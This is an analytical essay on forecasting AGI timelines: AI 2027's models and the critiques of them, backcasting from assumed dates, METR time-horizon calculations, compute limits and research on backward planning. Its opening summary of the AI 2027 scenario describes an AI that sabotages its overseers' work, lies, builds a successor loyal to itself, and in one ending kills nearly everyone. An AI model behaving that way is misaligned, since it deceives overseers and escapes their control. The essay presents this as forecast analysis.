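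If each multiplier in the table holds until the next one, the first eight months of 2027 contain 63 months, or over five years, of ordinary algorithmic progress: six months' worth in January and February, 12 from March to May, 20 in June and July, and 25 in August. September adds another four years.

A multiplier describes the relative speed of research and doesn't add to what there is to discover. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but only until researchers reached diminishing returns and physical limits. If human researchers would have reached those limits after five to ten years, AI would reach them after 18 to 37 days.

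To date the milestones after March 2027, AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* first estimates how long each step would take with only humans working on it, then uses the multiplier to shorten that time to allow for AI's help. A hypothetical step that would take people four years takes just under five months at an average multiplier of 10, but almost ten months if the true multiplier is 5. Nobody had measured a multiplier anywhere near 10 at the time, so the dates from spring 2027 onward depend heavily on the authors' judgement.

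### Two endings

The story splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain's researchers have evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging work that could expose it, but they can't prove it, and a pause might give China the lead. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to pause, and the vote is 6–4 in both endings.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests rather than OpenBrain's. Agent-5 wins the trust of American officials and takes over more and more of their work. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both. The new AI has no loyalty to either country, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

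In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to slow down and reassess. Researchers cut off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, catch the copies telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but people can read its reasoning. By April 2028 its descendant Safer-4 is superintelligent and appears to do what its makers want. The United States and China agree to a treaty that July, and people later settle the solar system. A small committee controls the AIs, and AI 2027 leaves open whether it ever gives up that power.

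The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible. For the slowdown ending, they decided that humans would remain in control, then looked for the most likely path to that outcome from October 2027. This ending is only partly a backcast, because its starting point was also fixed and the authors still tried to make each event follow plausibly from the last. They found it harder to write, and it went through several versions.

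The race ending is therefore AI 2027's forecast of what would happen after October 2027, while the slowdown ending describes what would probably have to happen for humans to stay in control and gives little indication of how likely that is. The committee has to act on incomplete evidence, dozens of outside experts have to join in time, and researchers have about three months to find a training method that gives an AI the right goals. The United States also has to win back the lead over China that it loses by giving up its best model. If any of these steps fails, the slowdown ending probably won't happen. The AI Futures Project acknowledges making "optimistic technical alignment assumptions", meaning assumptions about how easily developers can give AI the goals they intend.

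AI 2027 doesn't recommend either of its endings. Its authors later published the path they do recommend as AI 2040: Plan A. In that scenario, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, a verified deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040.

### The models behind the 2027 date

Much of the case for 2027 is in a separate document, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimates when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder. *AI 2027* places this in March 2027. *Timelines Forecast* defines the milestone as the company being able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

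One of their two methods, time-horizon extension, carries METR's trend forward, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years of work, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more.

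The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. It subtracts about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released. Finally, it speeds up the whole timeline to account for AI's help with research.

This last step has a large effect, as Lifland's median values show. The horizon has to grow from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours. That is an 80,000-fold increase, which takes just over 16 doublings. The table compares the resulting date with the date from the full model.

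| Growth in the time horizon | Without AI's help | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2031 | September 2028 |
| Superexponential | July 2028 | January 2027 |

With these values, even the superexponential curve doesn't meet the requirement until after 2027 unless AI speeds up its own development. Assuming that speedup makes the date a year and a half to almost three years earlier. With Jurkovic's much lower requirement, the superexponential curve meets it in November 2027 without the speedup.

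The other method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has compared AI with human experts. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores, which reached the level of the best humans in 2026. They then listed what an AI with that score would still lack and estimated how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives everyone's medians in months.

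| What the AI must still learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handle very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Manage several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Master skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
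| Do all this far faster and more cheaply | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 43 | 33 | 75 |

Lifland and Jurkovic had fairly good data for task length and for cost and speed, but estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. The forecasters disagree most where there is little data. For example, Jurkovic thought AI would need three months to learn to work without ready-made tests, while FutureSearch thought it would need 18.

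### The most likely year and the median

Finally, each forecaster adjusted for factors the models leave out, such as geopolitics and the economy. These are the median years for the arrival of a superhuman coder, with 80% intervals.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
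| Final forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

All the model-based forecasts had 2027 as one of the most likely years. AI 2027 set its story then because it was roughly the authors' modal year, though nobody's final median was 2027.

In the first footnote of the original version, the authors wrote that the scenario depicted "something like our mode" and that their medians for AGI were somewhat later. Many people took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027, and in November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the page to prevent such misunderstandings.

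### The dispute over the superexponential curve

The group had offered $100 for any error and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about an important forecast. The most detailed response came in June 2025 from titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The simulation was only about 300 lines of code, so an outsider could examine it closely.

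Much of the critique concerns the superexponential curve. With Lifland and Jurkovic's values, it reaches an infinite time horizon after 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, in December 2028, whatever time horizon it starts from. If the best AI in March 2025 could handle only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, that would delay a superhuman coder by more than two years on the exponential curve but by less than four months on the superexponential one.

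A forecast based on AI's present abilities should depend more on those abilities than this one does. Lifland at first disputed this objection from a commenter, then agreed that the model gave unreasonable results if the starting horizon was very short. Growth could still be superexponential. Lifland and Jurkovic argued for this on the grounds that, for people at least, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. But this argument doesn't establish that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before, rather than 2% or 20%, and the forecast date depends on that number.

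The curves also fit the past poorly. METR's 50% horizon doubled about 11 times between GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. If we run the curves backward through those doublings, the superexponential one reaches GPT-2's level in early 2017, two years too early, and an exponential one with a 4.5-month doubling time reaches it in early 2021, two years too late.

How much this matters depends on what the curves are for. Someone who thinks progress sped up in 2024 wouldn't expect a curve fitted to the recent pace to match 2019. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a review of the dispute, traces many of the disagreements to how closely a forecast's calculations and graphs should match past data, and argues that titotal sometimes asks for too much. But the superexponential curve was supposed to describe how horizons grow in general, so the older data are relevant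 to it. In a response titled *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger also found the curve suspicious, and had already set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code.

Lifland replied that the model had flaws but was the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it showed readers where the dates came from and let people like titotal find mistakes. The two sides were closer on the main conclusion than the tone of the dispute suggests. Titotal accepted that it's reasonable not to dismiss AGI in 2027 out of hand, and objected most to people basing life decisions on a rough model. Defenders answered that people have to make those decisions anyway, and asked which model they should use instead.

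### What the authors changed

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after earlier feedback. The revision moved the time-horizon-extension median from 2027 to 2029 and the benchmarks-and-gaps median from 2028 to 2030. titotal, who wrote most of the critique before seeing the revised version, said it addressed some of the objections but not most of them.

In December 2025 the authors replaced a graph in *AI 2027* because they had generated its curve incorrectly. The new graph included an actual run of the model. They also added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in how the code estimated how much AI speeds up research. If the multiplier is 1.1 today and will be 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives, they had intended it to be about 1.9 halfway there, but the code made it about 3.1. This bug alone had made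 the model's median forecast about nine months earlier.

At the end of that month, the group released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. It still uses METR's trend to estimate how capable an AI must be to automate coding, but it models the research process in more detail. Its main inputs are the leading company's computing power and human workforce, which both grow more slowly in later years as money, chips and recruits become harder to find.

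The model then simulates a feedback loop. Computing power and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which does more of the coding. Researchers can then test more ideas, some of which lead to better algorithms. Once AI has taken over the coding, further gains come mainly from what the group calls research taste, or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The loop is slowed by the computing power that experiments need and by the growing difficulty of finding good new ideas. The group runs the simulation many times with different assumptions to get a range of dates for an automated coder, for an AI that can replace all human AI researchers, and for superintelligence.

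With Lifland's median values, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the superexponential version of the old model. Roughly two years of the delay come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Slower growth in computing power and staff adds about a year, and counting the computing power that experiments need adds about another. The rest comes from revised estimates, mostly of how the time horizon grows.

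The group attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. That's a problem for anyone who took the April dates as a reading of the data, because the group moved them by years when the world hadn't changed very much. The models also turned out to contain several mistakes Lifland hadn't known about in April, which vindicates his decision to allow for such mistakes by putting his final forecast later than either model's median.

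The forecast for what happens after coding is automated also changed. In the old model, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the one before, which took the story from a superhuman coder to superintelligence in nine months. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste improves. But doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations, so a sudden acceleration like the story's remains a real possibility.

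The new model's forecast still depends on the disputed shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's values, it puts the automated coder in 2029 if horizons grow superexponentially, in 2034 if they grow exponentially at the long-run pace, and in 2030 if they grow exponentially at the more recent pace of doubling every four months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out superexponential growth by design. It also treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so it doesn't estimate how quickly superintelligence would follow.

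## How is a pathway worked backward from an assumed AGI date?

A backcast starts from an assumed date, whereas the models behind AI 2027 produce a date as their result. Energy planners developed backcasting about fifty years ago for a different purpose.

### Backcasting in energy policy

In the 1970s, most energy forecasters assumed that consumption would keep growing as it had, and that large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants would meet the demand. The American physicist Amory Lovins argued that future demand would depend mainly on present policy, so planners could describe the energy system they wanted and then work back to the policies that would produce it. John Robinson, of the University of Waterloo, named the method in *Energy backcasting* (1982). He divided it into six steps, which he developed further in *Futures under glass* (1990).

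Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, list the steps. The second column of this table adapts each one to AGI.

| Robinson's step | In a backcast from AGI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Determine objectives | Decide what the exercise is for, such as finding out whether 2030 is believable |
| Specify goals, constraints and targets | Define AGI and choose something measurable to stand in for it |
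| Describe the present system | Measure what the best AI can do now |
| Specify exogenous variables | List what the path takes for granted, such as no war over Taiwan's chip factories |
| Undertake scenario analysis | Work out what has to be true in each year before 2030 |
| Undertake impact analysis | Ask what the path would cost and what else it would change |

The fourth step is easy to skip. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how their timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. Forecasters can do this only if they first write down which scenario they have assumed.

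Damsø and colleagues followed a similar procedure for the Region of Zealand, an area of 17 municipalities in eastern Denmark. Their target was to run the region entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. Demand was 96 petajoules in 2008, and they projected that it would reach 187 by 2050 without intervention. They ruled out imported biomass because growing it can change how people use land elsewhere. That left about 129 petajoules, too little for the projected demand, but savings and efficiency measures could bring demand down to 75. So the region has to make at least 58 of a possible 112 petajoules of savings, and in practice more, because converting energy wastes some of it.

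The planners got that requirement by comparing the demand forecast with a target, so they needed both.

Some authors who use backcasting start from the present and write forward with the end in mind, as Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006) point out in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*. The same is true of AGI timelines. An author who assumes AGI will arrive in 2030 can write the entry for 2027 first and the one for 2029 last. The result is still a backcast, because every entry has to lead to AGI in 2030.

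### When the end is assumed instead of wanted

Robinson wanted to know how people could reach a desirable future. Most AGI backcasts assume only that AGI arrives by a certain date, whether or not anyone wants it to, and this changes what their steps mean.

In the Zealand plan, the steps are actions that people can choose to take. If the savings fall short, the region can try harder, allow imported biomass after all, or move the target to 2060. In an AGI backcast, most steps are conditions that have to hold, such as a large enough supply of chips. An author who finds that one of these conditions probably won't hold has no plan to adjust and should put less trust in the date.

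Part of the original backcasting method carries over unchanged. Robinson's definition, as quoted on the website of the consultancy The Cynefin Co, includes determining whether the desired future is physically feasible. That question applies equally to a future that no one has chosen as a goal.

Whether a future is desirable also depends on who is backcasting. A company that sets itself a date for building an automated researcher, as OpenAI has, can backcast in Robinson's sense. AI 2027 came close to doing so when it fixed an ending in which humans stay in control. Other backcasts start from a future that people want to avoid, and Kok (2011) describes the end points of backcasting scenarios as mostly either attractive or disagreeable. Someone who fears AGI can use a backcast to look for places to intervene, because it lists what has to happen first.

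Robinson proposed backcasting for changes 20 to 100 years ahead, long enough to replace most power stations and many habits, but a backcast from AGI in 2030 covers only about four years. Chip factories and large power plants take years to build, so much of what will exist in 2030 depends on decisions already made. Present trends therefore limit the possible paths much more tightly than they do in energy planning.

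The Swedish researchers Höjer and Mattsson added a step to backcasting that is useful for AGI timelines. Before working backward, the planner compares the target with the best available forecasts. In their version, if the forecasts suggest the target is unlikely to be met, the planner looks for policies that would change course. In an AGI backcast, a large gap between the target date and the forecasts is mainly a reason to doubt the date.

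### Seven paths to 2040

Lance Eliot, who writes about AI for Forbes, published what may be the plainest AGI backcast in his 2025 columns. He assumed AGI would arrive in 2040 and filled in the years before it. He also named seven shapes the path might take: linear, S-curve, hockey stick (nearly flat for years, then steep), rambling (up and down), moonshot (a sudden leap), never-ending and dead end.

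Only five of these shapes fit the assumption that AGI arrives in 2040. Neither a never-ending path nor a dead end reaches AGI, so anyone who takes them seriously has to allow that it may not arrive that year. A year-by-year list that starts from the assumption can't show how likely these two shapes are, because the assumption already excludes them.

The other five pathways all reach AGI in 2040 but differ in nearly every way before then. As an invented example, suppose that AI can automate 10% of a fixed list of tasks in 2025 and 100% in 2040. A straight line adds six percentage points each year, while an exponential curve grows by about 17% a year. The S-curve starts and ends flat, and the moonshot comes in 2039.

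| Shape of the path | 2025 | 2030 | Halfway (mid-2032) | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 100% |
| S-curve | 10% | 33% | 55% | 77% | 100% |
| Exponential | 10% | 22% | 32% | 46% | 100% |
| Moonshot | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 100% |

If AI can automate 22% of the tasks in 2030, it is far behind schedule on the straight line but exactly on schedule on the exponential curve. On the moonshot path, even 10% in 2038 would not be behind schedule. So a waypoint can test a timeline only if the author specifies the shape of the path.

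The curves in a backcast all start from the same past and reach the same target on the assumed date, so none can grow to infinity or level off below the target. Curves in a forward timeline share only the past. A backcast therefore looks more precise than a forecast, but all of the extra precision comes from assuming the endpoint.

Entries written in words are tied even less closely to a particular year. For example, "AI agents become common in offices" could often move from 2029 to 2032 without changes to the entries around it.

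### How fast would AI have to improve?

A backcast becomes much easier to test when its target is a number. The earlier formula for the date at which the time horizon reaches a target can be turned round to give the growth that a date requires:

required doubling time = time available ÷ log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

If the working-year horizon of 2,000 hours again stands in for AGI, the target is just under seven doublings from the 16 hours that METR reported in May 2026. The end of 2030 is 1,698 days after METR's report, so the horizon would have to double every 244 days on average to reach 2,000 hours by then.

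The next table repeats the calculation for other target dates. It compares the results with METR's January 2026 estimates (196 days per doubling since 2019, 89 days since 2024) and with later estimates of about four months per doubling.

| 2,000-hour horizon by the end of | Doubling time required | Compared with the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 86 days | Slightly faster than the fastest |
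| 2028 | 139 days | Somewhat slower than the later readings |
| 2029 | 191 days | About the same as the average since 2019 |
| 2030 | 244 days | Slower than all of them |
| 2040 | 768 days | About a quarter of the average pace since 2019 |

AI could improve more slowly than it has on average since 2019 and still reach a 2,000-hour time horizon by the end of 2030. To reach it by the end of 2027, AI would have to improve for about 20 months at a pace slightly faster than the fastest METR has measured.

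Eliot's date of 2040 has the opposite difficulty. If a 2,000-hour horizon arrives at the same time as AGI, progress has to slow by a factor of about four and stay slow for 14 years. That could happen if money or electricity ran short. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 could also argue, quite plausibly, that a 2,000-hour horizon on tidy software tasks is a long way from AGI. But a late date needs an explanation as much as an early one does, and people who regard 2040 as the cautious choice don't always give one.

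The required rates depend on the starting value, which is a single uncertain measurement. At the bottom of METR's interval (8.5 hours), a target at the end of 2027 requires a doubling every 76 days, which is faster than any pace yet seen. At the top (55 hours), it requires one every 116 days, which is close to the recent pace. A target at the end of 2030 is less sensitive to the starting value, because even the lowest value requires a doubling only about every 215 days.

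The choice of target matters as much. Suppose AGI has to complete year-long tasks 80% of the time instead of half the time, and that today's 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon then has to double more than nine times, which means doubling every 183 days to reach the target by the end of 2030, or every 65 days to reach it by the end of 2027.

### Filling in the years

To get waypoints, the author also has to choose the shape of the path. This table gives the time horizon in hours at the end of each year on three paths to the same target. On the middle path, the first doubling takes 327 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

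| End of | Doubling every 244 days | Doublings that get faster | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 31 | 26 | 293 |
| 2027 | 89 | 61 | 719 |
| 2028 | 251 | 162 | 1,147 |
| 2029 | 709 | 505 | 1,573 |
| 2030 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The world has already passed the first waypoint on two of these paths. METR's November update estimated the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 40 hours, or one work week. Straight-line growth would have put the horizon above 150 hours by then. This is good evidence against straight-line growth, but it isn't evidence against AGI in 2030, because the other two paths also reach AGI that year.

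A horizon of 160 hours at the end of 2028 would be similarly ambiguous. It would be more than a third below the waypoint in the first column but almost exactly at the waypoint in the second. Missing a waypoint counts against the path, but it counts against the date only if every other reasonable path to that date also passes through a similar waypoint.

An author can also run the calculation again whenever a new measurement arrives. If the horizon was 40 hours in early September 2026, reaching 2,000 hours by the end of 2030 requires a doubling every 280 days, a slower pace than before. For the end of 2027, the requirement is still 86 days. The horizon grew quickly between May and September, but that target needed it to. (METR used longer tasks in November, and its 16-hour figure was a lower bound, so the two measurements don't give a reliable growth rate between them.)

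If progress stalls, the horizon will have to grow faster afterward to meet the 2030 date. If it were only 50 hours at the end of 2027, it would have to double more than five times in the next three years, or once every 206 days. That is still slower than the average pace since 2019, so 2030 would remain plausible even after a fairly disappointing 2027.

### Starting from what AGI would need

Nobody has shown that AGI needs a 2,000-hour horizon. A stricter backcast first estimates what AGI would need, without reference to any date, and then estimates when those requirements could be met.

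Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is the best-known attempt. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She used biology as a guide to how many computing operations the training would require.

Her lowest estimate starts from one human life. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to grow up and master a profession, the learning takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. Her highest starts from the evolution that produced the brain, and counts the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, which she put at around 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most of the weight to estimates in between, based on how much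 training a neural network would need if it ran about as much computation per second as a brain.

Cotra then projected how fast hardware would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the compute requirement, and how much developers would be willing to spend. Her probability for each date was the chance that an affordable training run would meet the requirement by then. In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough.

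The report's weak point is the link it draws between biology and machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that we can't infer from the resources a brain uses how much a machine working on different principles would need. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. If we will be able to afford, within this century, as much computation as a brain-like network plausibly needs, it's hard to be confident that AGI is centuries away. That defence is reasonable, but a bound lacks most of the precision that a year-by-year timeline needs.

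Some of the trends were also wrong. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years divides the requirement by 16, while halving every eight months divides it by about 33,000.

One reader in that discussion summarizes Aschenbrenner's argument from growth in effective compute, which does not estimate how much compute AGI would require. Another reader asks whether this is just tracing a trend line, and it is, or very nearly. Cotra's estimate of the requirement may have been badly wrong, but it was made independently of the trend, and a backcast without such an estimate becomes a forward extrapolation.

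Despite the trouble with the original, compute-based models are still popular. Their central estimates now fall in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues.

### Could the inputs exist by 2030?

In a 2024 scaling study, Epoch AI examined whether the world could supply the resources needed for training compute to keep growing about fourfold a year for another six years. The calculation did not include AGI.

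The electricity estimate shows how this works. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, used about 27 megawatts during training. A run in 2030 that stayed on the trend would be about 5,000 times larger. It wouldn't need 5,000 times as much power, though, because Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double the work done per watt, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these divide the power needed by 24:

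27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5,600 megawatts

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts, the output of about six large nuclear reactors. It then estimated how much power developers could obtain, and made similar estimates for three other constraints. The table gives the largest training run that each constraint would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Largest run, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 10,000 times |
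| Chip production | 50,000 times |
| Training data | 80,000 times |
| Delays inside the computer cluster | 1,000,000 times |

The last constraint exists because training steps have to run in sequence, and each takes some minimum time no matter how many chips are used. A run that has to finish within months therefore has a maximum size. Each figure in the table is the middle of a range that spans at least a factor of ten.

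A training run needs all four at once, so the smallest limit, electricity, determines how large the run can be. That limit allows a run of roughly the size the trend required, if developers are willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

Epoch AI's later work largely supports this. In 2025 Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, a range that includes the earlier figure. *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?*, also published by Epoch AI in 2025, again found that growth could continue until 2030. The 2024 study couldn't establish whether companies would use the extra compute for larger training runs, and OpenAI didn't do so with GPT-5.

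Cotra estimated how much training compute would be needed, and Epoch AI estimated how much could be available, so the two estimates can be compared. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the feasible run in 2030 would use about 10,000 times as many, or 2 × 10²⁹. With ten years of algorithmic progress at Cotra's slower rate, that run would be equivalent to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations using 2020 methods. At the faster rate that Epoch AI measured, it would be equivalent to about 7 × 10³³. Both figures are far above Cotra's lifetime estimate of 10²⁴ and far below her evolutionary estimate of 10⁴¹.

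If AGI takes little more compute than a human lifetime of learning, compute shouldn't delay it past 2030, but if it takes something like a repeat of evolution, AGI by 2030 is impossible. The uncertainty about how much compute the world can supply is now small compared with the uncertainty about how much AGI needs, and studying the power supply can't reduce the latter.

### A path exists for almost any date

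A careful author could write coherent timelines to AGI in 2028, 2030 and 2040, each with sensible waypoints, but at most one of them can be right. A coherent path to a date is no evidence for that date, because a competent author can write one whether or not AGI will arrive then. Readers may still find the date more believable afterwards, since the author has helped them imagine it.

Defenders of backcasting can reply that some paths have less plausible requirements than others. If a date requires growth much faster than anyone has observed, or more generating capacity than anyone can build in time, that is evidence against the date. A Redwood Research author reasoned this way about Anthropic's early-2027 date.

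Suppose that AGI requires a 2,000-hour horizon, and that a forecaster gives a 15% chance of reaching one by the end of 2027. To be consistent, the forecaster can give AGI at most a 15% chance of arriving by then.

But the ceiling holds only if the condition is necessary. If AI could take over most economically valuable work with a 200-hour horizon, because people had learned to divide long projects into short ones, the forecaster's 15% would no longer cap the probability of AGI. The growth rate that counts as implausible can also change. In January 2026, METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days over the previous two years. Someone in early 2024 who knew only the average since 2019 would probably have dismissed a timeline that required this pace, since it was more than twice as fast as that average.

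Missing the requirement counts against a date much more than meeting it counts in favor. A forecaster might give a 90% chance of a 2,000-hour horizon by the end of 2030, given how slowly AI would have to improve to miss it. If the same forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI with such a horizon would be AGI, and that AGI can't arrive without one, the probability of AGI by then is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. The 90% comes from the backcast. The 50% requires evidence about what a long horizon on software tasks means for the rest of people's work.

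## Does reasoning backward, or in detailed stories, improve judgement?

Working out a path to AGI in 2030 might make someone a better judge of the date, even though a coherent path is no evidence that AGI will arrive then. The exercise could bring to mind obstacles that a forecaster would otherwise miss, but it could also make 2030 seem more likely merely because the forecaster has pictured it. Psychologists have found some evidence for both effects, mostly in experiments on exams, elections and other subjects unrelated to AI.

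### Explaining an event as if it had already happened

Advocates of backward reasoning often cite a figure that the psychologist Gary Klein gave in a Harvard Business Review (2007) article. He wrote that imagining an event has already occurred improves "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Klein was recommending the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why.

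The 30% figure comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who asked people to explain events that were either certain or only possible. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, people gave about 30% more reasons when they imagined the event as certain, but nobody assessed the quality of those reasons. The experiment therefore doesn't support Klein's word "correctly".

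Certainty, rather than looking backward in time, may have produced the extra reasons. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington varied the two separately and found that people gave longer explanations for events presented as certain, whether past or future. For AGI, this suggests that "Assume AGI arrives in 2030. Why?" would work about as well as "It is 2031 and AGI arrived last year. Why?" Both should produce longer lists than "Might AGI arrive by 2030?"

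A longer list of reasons doesn't necessarily improve a forecast. Someone who explains only why AGI arrived will have extra reasons on one side. To balance them, they would have to explain just as carefully why it didn't arrive.

Better evidence on quality comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others ran a premortem. A panel of experts judged the results, and the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the serious problems that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. With only about 20 teams, the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that assuming an outcome can improve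 the reasons people find.

Finding risks is a different skill from judging how likely they are. In a 2010 study by Veinott and colleagues, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Lowering confidence helps people who are overconfident, but it would make an underconfident person's judgement worse.

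Premortems can also bias the reasons people give for failure. *Problems with Premortems (2021)*, a research poster, reports studies in which people who imagined their own failure tended to blame bad luck or the weather rather than their skill or effort. A forecaster who imagines that AGI hasn't arrived by 2030 might similarly blame a war over Taiwan and overlook their own mistaken assumption about how fast time horizons grow.

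### Planning backward from a deadline

People usually finish tasks later than they expect, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun before. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) tested whether planning from the deadline back to the present makes people's predictions more realistic. Participants were randomly assigned to plan backward, forward or in no specified order, then asked how long before the deadline they expected to finish.

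| People | Task | Backward | Forward | No set order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 232 students | Get ready for an imaginary date at 8 p.m. | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 136 students | Write an imaginary 12-page paper due in two weeks | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| 147 students | Finish a real project due within a month | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| 187 adults, recruited online | Finish a real project due within two weeks | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

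In all four experiments, backward planners expected to finish with less time to spare. The average effect was fairly modest, at 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen backward planner would have predicted a later finish than a randomly chosen other participant about six times in ten.

Only the experiment with adults compared predictions with outcomes. Among the 125 people who had finished by the follow-up two weeks later, forward planners had expected to finish 3.9 days early but finished 2.0 days early. Backward planners had expected to finish 2.8 days early and finished 2.6 days early. Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning eliminated the optimism.

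However, slightly more than half of the improvement came from when people finished rather than what they predicted. Compared with everyone else, backward planners predicted finishing about two-thirds of a day later but finished about three-quarters of a day sooner. The difference in actual finishing times could easily be chance. If it's real, backward planning helped people finish their projects sooner, which doesn't help someone forecast AGI. The comparison also leaves out 36 people who answered the follow-up but hadn't finished, and their predictions may have been the most optimistic.

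Nor is there much evidence that backward planners notice more obstacles. They expected more difficulty in both imaginary tasks, but not in either experiment with real projects. (The paper's pooled figure for obstacles is unreliable, because its table appears to repeat the date-night results under the final experiment. The figure for completion times is still about right.)

Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, studied motivation instead. Their five studies involved about 300 students, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*. In one study, described by Iasevoli (2018) in *Teach Students to Plan in Reverse, Study Suggests*, 53 American undergraduates arranged 15 study activities for a real exam. Those who planned backward from the exam said they would put in more effort than those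 who planned forward from the first day of studying. In another, 60 students at a Chinese business school planned for an imaginary job interview, with the same result.

People who planned backward also did better in an actual exam, although they hadn't aimed for higher grades. The Association for Psychological Science's *Trying to Get Ahead?* reports that the direction of planning made no difference for simple goals.

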